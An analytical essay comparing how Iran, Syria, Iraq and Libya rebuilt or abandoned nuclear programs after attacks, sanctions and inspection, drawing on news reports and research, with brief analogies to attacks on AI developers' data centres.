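Iran's leaders said openly that the 60 percent decision was a reply to the April attack. On 14 April, President Hassan Rouhani said this of both the decision and the plan to replace damaged centrifuges with more advanced ones (The Business Standard, *Iran's Rouhani says 60% enrichment is an answer to attack at Natanz*). Two days earlier, Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif had written to the UN secretary-general that Iran's nuclear measures would take a "significant upward leap" because of the sabotage (letter reproduced in United States Institute of Peace, USIP, 2021). The timing supports their claim, since a notice sent on 13 April is hard to explain without the explosion on 11 April, although governments often give flattering reasons for what they wanted to do anyway.

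Before the attack, on 22 February 2021, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had said that the country might enrich to 60 percent if it needed to. The attack may therefore have determined when Iran took the step, rather than whether it ever would.

The American withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018 explains why Iran was exceeding the deal's limits at all. Arab News' *Iran has enriched uranium to up to 63 percent purity, IAEA says* presents Iran's breaches as a consequence of the withdrawal, and the first ones came a year before the explosion at Natanz. But the withdrawal was almost three years old by April 2021, so it cannot explain why Iran raised its enrichment level that week.

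The law of December 2020 better explains the steps Iran took that winter. It accounts for the move to 20 percent enrichment, much of the growth in advanced centrifuges and the cut in inspections on 23 February. Parliament passed it within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, and the killing probably helped it through. But lawmakers had been working on the bill for months, and Iran had started its first underground cascade of IR-2m machines in November under a plan that went back to July, so it is hard to credit the killing with more than that.

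The most serious rival explanation for Iran's enrichment to 60 percent is that it wanted bargaining power. The attack came a week into talks in Vienna on restoring the 2015 deal, and Rouhani accused Israel of trying to weaken Iran's position there, according to Iran International's *Rouhani Calls 60% Enrichment 'Answer To Evil-Doing'*. Zarif offered in the same letter to stop all of Iran's nuclear measures once the United States had lifted its sanctions. Iran also announced the step in advance, carried it out under inspection and at first made very little material, which doesn't fit a secret rush for a bomb like Iraq's after Osirak.

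But Iran may have been both retaliating and bargaining. The attack had destroyed capacity that Iran could have traded away in Vienna, and enriching to 60 percent gave it something else to trade, quickly and with little effort. If so, the sabotage provoked Iran to respond, and the talks led it to choose a response it could trade away. The step was not harmless even if Iran meant it for bargaining, because the talks failed and Iran kept both the material and the experience of making it.

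The relocations are easier to attribute to the sabotage. Iran moved the advanced cascades after the 2020 explosion and the Karaj workshop after the 2021 attack, and the obvious reason for both moves was to protect against further attacks. The moves made the program harder to hit again, although the first reduced Iran's output somewhat.

Whether the April attack brought an Iranian bomb closer depends on what Iran would have done without it. If Iran would have stayed at 20 percent, the attack deprived it of a few months' production of low-enriched uranium but led it to build up a stock much nearer to weapons grade. If Iran would have gone to 60 percent later that year as the talks dragged on, the attack made it do so months earlier, while disabling roughly half of its main plant for part of that time. Khamenei's remark makes the second possibility plausible, but no public evidence shows which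 is correct.

### Stuxnet, the attack Iran did not notice

Iran had lost centrifuges to sabotage before. Stuxnet, a computer worm that Zarif blames on the United States and Israel, changed the speed of machines at Natanz while showing their operators normal readings. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) linked the worm to Iran's replacement of about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran replaced them within months. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argued that the evidence of serious damage was inconclusive, since Iran's enrichment capacity grew over the same period. By 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed.

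Iran also raised its enrichment level during the Stuxnet attack, from under 5 to 20 percent in February 2010. Its stated reason was to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran, after talks on supplying it from abroad had stalled. Iran was probably not retaliating for sabotage, as it did in 2021, because its engineers seem to have taken the breakages for ordinary faults, and security researchers did not identify the worm until June 2010.

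## What has limited Iran's rebuilding since June 2025

Iran needed four and a half months to restore its main enrichment plant after the sabotage of April 2021. It has made no comparable recovery since June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. In October 2026 not even Israel claimed that Iran was enriching uranium, according to The Straits Times' *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. But Iran has kept building underground, and it may still have enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs.

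The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit some of the same sites. By November large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but there was no peace agreement and the US navy was still blockading Iranian ports, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026).

Before the first attack, nobody had shown that Iran was building a bomb. The IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program, although it was seriously concerned about Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Rebuilding here therefore means recovering the ability to make a bomb, whether or not Iran's leaders have decided to make one.

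### The chain from ore to weapon

A mill turns uranium ore into yellowcake, a concentrated powder. A conversion plant turns yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. After enrichment, chemists turn the gas into metal, machinists shape the metal into a bomb core, and engineers surround the core with explosives that compress it. *The status of Iran's nuclear programme*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes the damage at each of these steps. It is the table's main source, and it mostly treats the two wars together.

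| Link | Destroyed or damaged | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Ore and yellowcake | Ardakan, the only yellowcake plant | Existing stocks of yellowcake |
| Conversion to gas | The only conversion plant, at Isfahan | No known plant |
| Centrifuge production | Many manufacturing and assembly sites | Undeclared centrifuges |
| Enrichment | Plants at Natanz and Fordow, and probably many of about 18,000 operating centrifuges | Nearly 4,000 centrifuges that were not operating, and a new plant at Isfahan |
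| Enriched stockpile | An unknown part of 440.9 kg at up to 60 percent | Probably several hundred kilograms, mostly at Isfahan |
| Uranium metal | The main facility, at Isfahan | Small laboratories elsewhere |
| Weapon design and testing | A vessel that Iran could have used to test explosives | Experience from earlier tests |
| People | An estimated 11 to 20 scientists killed | Probably many other trained scientists |

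The June 2025 strikes stopped Iran's enrichment and wrecked its conversion plant. By that November, Iranian officials were blaming the halt in enrichment on damage at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The 2026 war also damaged Parchin, a military complex near Tehran where Iran had tested explosives.

The stockpile of enriched uranium matters most. By an IAEA yardstick, its 440.9 kg would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in September 2025 that all of Iran's enriched material was under the rubble of the bombed sites. In March 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, put "a bit more than 200 kg" in the tunnels at Isfahan and some more at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks that 265 to 287 kg may be at Isfahan and up to 80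 kg at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Even Grossi's lower figure for Isfahan would be enough for four or five weapons if enriched further.

Most of this uranium is already stored as gas, in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. If Iran could get through the tunnels, it could move the cylinders without large vehicles, and it would not need a conversion plant to enrich the uranium further.

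It would also need few centrifuges. Albright and colleagues estimated that two cascades of advanced machines could make enough enriched uranium for one bomb in about four weeks. Iran's oldest model would take several times as long. Two cascades contain at most 350 machines, less than a tenth of the nearly 4,000 that were standing idle when the bombing began. Idle machines are also less vulnerable to blast than spinning ones.

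The new plant at Isfahan is the least understood part of Iran's enrichment chain. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. Diplomats say it is in a tunnel network that the bombing left largely intact. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Grossi had said in June that most people believed the stockpile was still nearby. If the plant has working centrifuges, Iran might have almost everything it needs to make weapons-grade uranium in one place.

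### Why the slowest link sets the date

Suppose separate teams repair all the damaged links at once. Production can start only when the slowest team has finished. If link *i* takes *r*ᵢ months to restore, and making the material then takes *q* months, the earliest finishing date is

max(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*ₙ) + *q* months from now,

where the maximum covers only the links that the chosen route needs. The link with the largest *r* is the bottleneck.

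How long Iran needs to rebuild depends on the route it takes, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose it needs 18 months to build a new conversion plant, 8 months to set up two cascades in a tunnel, 4 months to equip a metal workshop and 2 months to dig out its stockpile. If it starts again from ore, it has to wait 18 months for the conversion plant. If it uses the stockpile, it doesn't need that plant and waits 8 months for the cascades.

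Destroying the metal workshop and adding 3 months to that job would then not delay Iran, because the workshop would still be ready before the cascades. Adding 3 months to the work on the cascades would delay Iran by 3 months. The number of buildings destroyed is therefore a poor measure of a setback. The loss of Ardakan and the conversion plant delays Iran a great deal if it has to start from ore, but almost not at all if it can use several hundred kilograms of 60 percent uranium.

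Surveillance can change the route Iran takes to rebuild. American intelligence agencies watch Isfahan and have high confidence that they could detect and respond to an attempt to retrieve the stockpile. ECFR suggests that Iran might therefore leave the material alone and build a secret conversion plant instead. In the invented example, this would push the earliest date from 8 months to 18 without any new strikes.

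The formula assumes that the teams do not compete with each other, but they draw on the same money, imported parts and engineers. Competition for engineers hampered Iraq in the 1980s. The killing of scientists could slow several teams at once in the same way.

### Estimates of the setback

Within days of the June 2025 strikes, officials' estimates of how long Iran would need to rebuild ranged from a few months to many years. The lowest came from a preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which leaked on 24 June. CIA Director John Ratcliffe contradicted it the next day.

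Later assessments drew on more evidence. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong relays an early 2026 New York Times report on the view of American and Israeli intelligence agencies. Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program* (2026) summarises an analysis by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute. *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025) examines satellite images for signs of rebuilding.

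| Date | Who | Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | DIA | A setback of a few months | The program as a whole |
| June 2025 | CIA director | Years to rebuild several key facilities | Large plants |
| June 2025 | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | A setback of many years | Ability to develop weapons |
| June 2025 | IAEA director general | A few cascades could be running within months | Small-scale enrichment |
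| July 2025 | Pentagon spokesman | One to two years, probably closer to two | The program as a whole |
| July 2025 | IISS | Program "significantly disrupted", key facilities not destroyed | Physical damage |
| September 2025 | Albright and colleagues | Visible work does not indicate an ability to rebuild quickly | Destroyed parts of the program |
| Early 2026 | US and Israeli agencies | A setback of six months to a year | The program as a whole |

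Some of these claims are compatible, because Ratcliffe was talking about rebuilding large facilities and Grossi was talking about a few cascades. Iran could need years to replace 18,000 operating centrifuges and the factories that supplied them, but only months to set up the few hundred machines that would make its 60 percent uranium usable in a bomb. The shorter estimate would matter more to a government that wanted a single weapon than to one that wanted fuel for power stations.

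The estimates also depend on how much of the stockpile survived, how many centrifuges Iran had hidden and whether its leaders would risk using either. Nobody outside Iran knew these things in June 2025. The DIA's analysts had only a few days' evidence, and no inspector had seen the damage. Officials in Washington and Jerusalem had a political interest in estimating a long setback, since President Donald Trump had already claimed that the strikes "obliterated" the program.

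Iran also had no known date for finishing a bomb, so nobody could say how long the strikes delayed one. Most of the figures are instead estimates of how long Iran would need to recover lost capacity if it tried to and nobody interfered, not forecasts of what it would do. Read as a forecast, the estimate of six months to a year implied that Iran would regain its pre-strike capacity between December 2025 and June 2026.

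### What Iran repaired and what it built

Iran seems to have done little to rebuild in the eight months between the two wars, even though it was not being bombed. According to the New York Times report, it made almost no progress in six months towards restoring enrichment or building warheads. It had not started any new nuclear sites, though there was activity at two unfinished sites at Natanz and Isfahan. According to NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026), Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, later told Congress in writing that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability after June 2025.

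The Alma Research and Education Center, an Israeli institute, took a different view in February 2026. It reported that Iran was clearing debris and trying to restore damaged infrastructure, and satellite images from that month show a new roof over a destroyed building at Isfahan. The roof alone does not show that the building was coming back into use, because Iran might have built it to hide salvage work from satellites. Alma also reported that Iran was sealing tunnel entrances at Isfahan and moving centrifuges and other sensitive equipment to hardened sites. These measures protect what survived but do little to restore production.

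The evidence from after the second war is similar. On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the UN Security Council that since June 2025 the IAEA had identified no repair or reconstruction at any facility damaged in either year, according to Boston 25 News' *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear facilities damaged in US strikes* (2026). CNN also found no restoration at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz in images from June and July. But the images showed covers over bomb holes at Parchin and concrete mixers nearby, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*. This may be compatible with Grossi's statement if he meant only the civilian nuclear facilities that the IAEA used to inspect.

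All of this evidence is limited because Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The IAEA has to rely largely on satellite images, which do not show what goes on in tunnels. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that in February 2026, just before the second war, the agency could not verify whether Iran had suspended all enrichment. Large-scale rebuilding at the old plants would be hard to hide, but Iran could hide a few cascades in a tunnel much more easily.

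The most visible work has been at Pickaxe Mountain, a deep site about 2 km from Natanz where Iran began building a new assembly hall after the 2020 explosion. Analysts at first disagreed about whether the June 2025 strikes had sped up the work. In September 2025, Albright and colleagues saw late-stage construction at the same pace as before the war. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who studied the site that October, thought the pace had picked up. A Washington Post and PBS Frontline investigation also found more construction, as well as two fortified tunnel entrances (Taddonio, 2025, *Inside the Discovery of New Activity at Pickaxe Mountain*).

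The evidence of increased construction is stronger for 2026. In September CSIS published *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026), which combined ordinary satellite photographs with six years of radar images. Smooth desert looks dark in these radar images, while walls, buildings and compacted roads look bright, so analysts can track activity over time. OKDIARIO's *Ni las bombas ni el acuerdo con EEUU lo han frenado* (2026) describes the three phases CSIS found: excavation and early construction from 2020 to April 2024, a quieter period until January 2026, and then the heaviest activity since work began. That timing suggests that any increase in late 2025 was small.

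Since January, Iran has paved the internal roads, reinforced the entrances and cleared away excavated rock. The analysts think it has probably moved from digging to fitting out the interior. They saw no change at the Natanz plant itself. Outlook India's *Trump's Pickaxe Mountain Threat* reports that the analysts think the continuing construction suggests the underground site may not be ready for enrichment.

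The site may already contain centrifuges. Israeli intelligence told the United States that Iran had moved thousands of them there in autumn 2025, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. That number is possible, because nearly 4,000 machines were idle before the strikes. But no independent evidence supports the claim, and Israel had an interest in persuading Washington to act. CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026) reports that the CSIS analysts could neither confirm nor refute it. Even if the claim is true, stored centrifuges need power, piping and uranium gas before they can enrich anything.

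Sources also disagree about whether the site has been attacked. The Jerusalem Post lists it among the places that American and Israeli aircraft damaged, and images from March 2026 show a destroyed vehicle there. Outlook India reports that nobody had struck the underground complex directly, and Ynet (2026) reports that it came through both wars untouched.

Iran is building another new tunnel complex at Behjatabad, midway between Pickaxe and Isfahan. On 25 November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security described the construction as unusually fast. Work there became visible in December 2025, and a second tunnel began to appear in June 2026. The institute does not know what the site is for and cannot rule out a nuclear purpose, according to The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026).

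### Why Iran has held back

Physical damage is the simplest explanation for the slow recovery. The 2021 attack left Iran with an intact hall and spare machines to put in it, but after June 2025 it had lost the halls and many of the factories too. Hindustan Times also lists sanctions, economic strain and disrupted supply chains as obstacles. The second war then interrupted any repairs Iran might have planned for 2026.

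But damage does not fully explain which projects Iran chose. It found the workers, concrete and excavating equipment for Pickaxe and Behjatabad but left Natanz and Fordow in ruins. It has also made no known attempt to recover the uranium at Isfahan, although American agencies reportedly believe Iran can still reach it through a narrow opening. Retrieving it would take much less work than building a tunnel complex. The main difference is that the United States is watching Isfahan and has said it would respond to any attempt.

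Iran's construction fits this explanation. A new enrichment hall on the surface at Natanz would be an easy target while American and Israeli aircraft can return, so it makes more sense to prepare protected sites first, even if that delays enrichment. In July 2026 Trump threatened to hit Pickaxe too, which gave Iran a reason to strengthen the entrances further before installing anything valuable inside, or at least before operating it.

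Iran may also be holding back to bargain. An agreement it signed with the United States in June 2026 required it to leave its nuclear sites as they were, and its stockpile of enriched uranium has been central to the talks ever since. Trump declared the agreement over in July. By late November the talks had stalled because the United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and not resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Iran can still bargain with the uranium while it is buried, and digging it out could bring another attack. The public evidence does not show which of these reasons for leaving it there matters more.

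A loss of interest in nuclear weapons is a less likely explanation. During the 2026 war, hardliners called more openly for a bomb and for Iran to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the death of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, strengthened them. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said in November that the country would not give up "a single atom" of its enriched material. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that Iran's case for building a weapon may be growing. This doesn't prove that Iran's leaders have decided to build one, but some of them have plainly become more determined, while known enrichment has stayed at zero. Surveillance and the threat of another strike can apparently keep a program slow even as support for it grows.

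The restraint on Iran's rebuilding may not last. Maintaining it has involved the United States in a long and unpopular war, and disruption to shipping in the Strait of Hormuz has raised oil prices. The attackers also have less information about Iran's uranium. Before the strikes, IAEA inspectors could estimate Iran's 60 percent stock to a tenth of a kilogram, but now they cannot confirm where any of it is. Iran refuses to resume inspections while the United States threatens further attacks, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Every month of work on deep tunnels also makes the threat of an air strike less effective. If Iran finishes a site that bombs cannot reach and moves its uranium there unseen, it could go from almost no progress to weapons-grade material within weeks.

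The same kind of pressure would work on only part of a damaged AI program. A large replacement data centre takes a long time to build and is easy to see from space, so an attacker could watch the work and threaten to destroy it again. Copying model weights to another site can't be seen that way. A developer with surviving weights and scattered chips could continue some of its research out of sight, including work on reducing the compute its AI systems need, even with no construction under way at its largest site.

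## Why Syria, Libya and Iraq after 1991 did not rebuild

Iran has kept building underground even while it is not known to be enriching uranium, but three other states stopped altogether. Syria never replaced the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, Iraq never resumed its nuclear weapons program after the 1991 Gulf War, and Libya handed over its program in 2003. Nobody had bombed Libya's program, so its case is useful only for showing what besides an attack can end a weapons effort.

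### Syria after al-Kibar

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. The design followed North Korea's plutonium reactor at Yongbyon, according to *Hetvenhárom tonna urán került elő Szíriában, lezárták az Aszad-korszak atomügyét* in the Hungarian daily Népszava. The reactor was to run on natural uranium, so Syria needed no enrichment plant. The IAEA's Rafael Grossi said in 2026 that it was "almost completed" (Zappei and Colborne 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*).

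Before the strike, Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the site, but Bush expected "severe blowback" from an unannounced attack, according to his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Israel acted alone, and both sides then kept quiet. Israel did not admit the strike until 2018. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, denied the building had been a reactor, and his government bulldozed the ruins. Grossi thinks Syria may also have set off explosions there to frustrate investigators.

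Both governments had reason to stay silent about the strike. Israel's silence spared Assad a public humiliation that he might have felt obliged to avenge, and Assad could hardly complain about losing a reactor without admitting that Syria had broken the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This helps explain why Syria did not retaliate, even after American officials described the reactor publicly in 2008. It is a weaker explanation for why Syria did not rebuild, because a government can also rebuild in secret.

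Dependence on foreigners is a better explanation. In *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that a strike can stigmatise a program and make suppliers less willing to help. Syria could not easily replace North Korean designs and engineers, and after the raid foreign intelligence services were watching for any renewed contact.

Iraq also lost its foreign reactor supplier in 1981, but it had the oil money and physicists to switch to enrichment. Syria was poorer, and its only declared reactor was a tiny research model near Damascus. Losing a supplier seems to stop a program only when the state's own people can't manage another route.

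Syria's civil war ruled out a large secret project, especially once the government lost control of much of Deir ez-Zor. But the war began in 2011, so it can't explain why Syria did not rebuild in the three and a half years after the raid.

For a long time the evidence about those years was poor. Inspectors visited al-Kibar in 2008 and could not return until August 2026, according to Fayez and Dincel's *Syria grants IAEA access to Deir ez-Zor site for 1st time* (2026). In 2011 the IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its obligations. The agency took samples at three related locations in 2024, shortly before Assad fell, and found uranium left by human activity, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025).

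In July 2026 Syria's new government told the IAEA about a hidden store. Liechtenstein's *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) quotes Grossi, the agency's chief, as saying that inspectors had to "tear down walls" to reach it. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026) reports that some 55 tonnes of it were already in fuel rods that Syria had made itself. At al-Kibar, excavators uncovered cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) reports that the IAEA also linked another location to "planned reprocessing activities", meaning the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. On 9 September the IAEA's board declared that Syria was no longer in breach.

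The reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes of uranium, so Syria's rods amounted to roughly one full load. Assad's government kept that fuel for 17 years without a reactor to put it in. It may have been preserving an option or only hiding evidence, but without a reactor the fuel did not bring Syria any closer to a bomb.

The discovery also shows how much inspectors can miss, since they did not find 73 tonnes of uranium for almost 19 years. The evidence that Syria did not rebuild is stronger now, because a government with no reason to protect Assad has opened the sites. Népszava reports no public evidence that Syria ever separated plutonium, and no finding of a working reprocessing plant. Ya Libnan's *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) describes the sites that survived the raid as mostly inactive. However, the board has not asked Grossi to investigate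 North Korea's part. Pescali's *The UN buried Syria's nuclear noncompliance* (2026) reports that excavation was still under way in December and that the question of the suppliers remained open.

### Iraq under inspection and sanctions

Iraq did not fully restart its nuclear program after 1991, but by then it had lost a war and was under controls that no air raid could have imposed. Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, wrote that the Iraqi and Syrian programs "were never fully resumed" after Israel's two raids. The American Conservative quotes him and rightly objects that this skips the 1980s, when Iraq built its secret program.

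Bombing alone would probably not have ended Iraq's nuclear program. Fuhrmann notes that many American bombs missed their targets in 1991, and that some plants escaped because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. As a condition of the ceasefire, the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare and surrender everything connected with nuclear weapons. It kept a ban on Iraqi oil exports in place until Iraq complied.

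Iraq tried to hide nuclear equipment and documents from inspectors. In June 1991 Iraqi guards fired warning shots when inspectors photographed trucks carrying away parts of the electromagnetic separators. That September, other inspectors found documents on weapon design, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days to stop them from taking the papers. The inspectors nevertheless destroyed the main equipment and buildings, and by early 1994 the IAEA had removed all the highly enriched uranium from the country. Iraq handed over many more documents in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, who had run the program, defected to Jordan.

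The United States backed the inspectors with force. In January 1993 it fired cruise missiles at the Zaafaraniyah plant, near Baghdad, to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors. In December 1998 it and Britain bombed Iraq. Fuhrmann could identify only one target in that campaign with any relevance to the nuclear program, a plant that housed machine tools.

The inspectors left just before the 1998 bombing and did not return until November 2002. Those four years are the most informative part of the Iraqi case, because Iraq still had many trained scientists and faced no inspections. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Saddam had ended the program in 1991, found no concerted effort to restart it, and judged that Iraq's ability to do so had steadily decayed.

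Saddam seems to have remained interested in rebuilding. The Iraq Survey Group believed he wanted to recover some weapons capability once sanctions ended, and he tried to keep his nuclear scientists employed. One of them, Mahdi Obeidi, buried centrifuge drawings and a few components in his garden in 1991, and they were still there in 2003. A hidden copy of an AI system's weights would also go unused if its developer had no chips to run it on.

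Iraq did not rebuild its program, even though it had little reason to trust that complying would end sanctions. American leaders said in 1991 that sanctions should stay while Saddam ruled, and a 1998 law made removing him official US policy. Sanctions also impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and Iraq's record of concealment left foreign governments unsure whether the program had ended. The United States and its allies invaded partly because they wrongly believed that Iraq had restarted it.

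### What Libya gave up, and what happened to Gaddafi

Libya had tried to acquire nuclear weapons since the 1970s but had made little progress. In the late 1990s it turned to the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold centrifuge technology. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges and received drawings for a bomb, but it had few people who could assemble or run the centrifuges. By its own account, it had not enriched any uranium when it gave up the program.

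Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had strong economic reasons to settle. The UN had imposed sanctions in 1992 over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. The UN suspended them in 1999, after Libya handed over two suspects, and lifted them in September 2003, after Libya agreed to compensate the families. American sanctions still kept US companies out of Libya's oil industry.

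In March 2003, just before the invasion of Iraq, Gaddafi's envoys approached British intelligence and opened secret talks on Libya's weapons. That October, American and British agencies had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to Italy, where officials removed thousands of centrifuge parts bound for Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. American aircraft flew out the most sensitive equipment in January 2004. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions that year and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

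People still disagree about what persuaded Gaddafi. The timing of his approach suggests that he feared sharing Saddam's fate. But Libyan envoys had already raised disarmament with American officials in 1999, which suggests that he mainly wanted sanctions lifted. The seizure of the ship can't have started the talks, which were already seven months old. It probably made Libya more candid, because Libya could no longer deny having a centrifuge program. Soon afterwards, Libya let American and British experts see its sites for the first time.

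Gaddafi's improved relations with the West lasted little more than seven years. In March 2011 the United States, Britain, France and others began bombing his forces during an uprising, with the stated aim of protecting civilians, and rebels killed him that October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's disarmament a trick to weaken the country before an attack. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for shipping his nuclear equipment to the West in return for empty promises. North Korea repeated its point in 2018, when the American national security adviser, John Bolton, held up Libya as a model for North Korean disarmament.

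These statements are weak evidence of what changed either government's mind. North Korea had tested two nuclear weapons before 2011, and both governments wanted to justify programs they already had. Libya was also so far from a bomb in 2003 that keeping the program might not have saved Gaddafi. Still, any state that now receives a similar offer knows how Gaddafi's deal turned out. He lacked assurance, meaning a credible promise that a state that complies will not be punished anyway.

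### What the statistical studies can tell

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, is the main attempt to look beyond single cases. They gathered every instance they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They found statistically that this was more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict, when the target was highly autocratic and when the two states' foreign policies conflicted. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not appear to hold attackers back.

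That study explains which programs draw attacks, while *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines what the attacks achieve. It covers 16 attacks from 1942 to 2007 and compares those made in peacetime with those made during wars. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks did less, because they often missed or the attacker didn't know where the important sites were. Attacks worked best when the target was still far from a bomb, which is also when they are hardest to justify under international law.

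Both authors were sceptical in 2012 that bombing Iran would work. They thought Iran could rebuild destroyed facilities "in relatively short order", because it had its own experts and relied less on foreign help than Iraq and Syria had. Iran has not done so since June 2025. It does have the expertise they described, but they gave less weight to the possibility that attackers would keep watching and threaten to return. They also thought an Israeli attack fairly unlikely because the two countries had never fought directly. Israel and Iran then exchanged missile and air strikes in 2024, so the 2025 attack fits their theory.

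The historical record is difficult to interpret because attackers choose their targets. Fuhrmann observes that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility whose loss would delay the rest of the program. States have also considered attacking harder targets and decided against it. The United States drew up options for attacking China's program in the early 1960s and considered striking North Korea in 1994, and India planned to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s. All three programs later produced nuclear weapons.

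Attackers' choice of targets can make bombing look effective even if it changes nothing. Suppose there are five weak programs, four of which would fail by themselves, and five strong ones, of which only one would. If attackers bomb only the weak programs and the bombing has no effect, four of the five bombed programs will fail, compared with one of the five left alone.

The choice of targets can also make attacks look worse than they are. If states attack the rivals they fear most, as the 2010 study found, they may be picking unusually determined governments, which are more likely to rebuild. There are too few cases to tell which bias is larger. Of the only two peacetime targets in the 2011 study, Iraq built a bigger program and Syria did not. An analyst who started with no view about how often attacked states rebuild could conclude from those two cases only that the rate is probably between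 9 and 91 percent.

Governments also change their programs in response to earlier attacks. The blog Duck of Minerva quotes a 2004 brief from the University of Pittsburgh's Ridgway Center, which predicted that later raids would be less effective than the one on Osirak because states were learning to disperse and hide their facilities. Syria had learned only part of that lesson, since it made its fuel away from al-Kibar and hid it well but still relied on a single reactor.

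### Conditions for rebuilding

The table compares the nuclear cases on the conditions that seem to matter most. Its entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Dependence on outsiders | Domestic expertise | Continuing inspection or threat | Acceptable way out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq after 1981 | High for reactors, lower for enrichment | Moderate | Weak: inspectors saw only declared sites | None on offer | Larger secret program |
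| Iraq after 1991 | Moderate | High | Very strong until 1998, then sanctions and air patrols | Doubtful: Washington wanted Saddam gone | No rebuilding |
| Libya in 2003 (not attacked) | Very high | Low | Strong: sanctions and fear of war | Normal relations | Program surrendered |
| Syria after 2007 | Very high | Low | Moderate: risk of another raid | Could deny the reactor had existed | No known rebuilding |
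| Iran after 2020–21 | Low | High | Moderate: more sabotage, fewer inspections | Talks that failed | Quick repair and higher enrichment |
| Iran after June 2025 | Low | High | Strong: surveillance and threat of strikes | Talks that stalled | New tunnels, no known enrichment |

Expertise alone does not predict rebuilding, because Iraq had more expertise after 1991 than after 1981 but rebuilt less. Where production did not resume, the state either depended heavily on outsiders or faced years of strong outside pressure. Libya is the only state in the table that openly agreed to an acceptable way out, and it had the least to give up. The table has only six cases, and they differ in too many ways to show how much each condition contributed.

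A leading AI power, such as the United States or China, would have plenty of domestic expertise. It would depend on outsiders mainly for chips, since even American companies rely on factories in Taiwan and on Dutch chipmaking machines. An attacker that could cut off that supply would have some of the leverage that sanctions gave over Iraq, but bombing one data centre would not give it that leverage.

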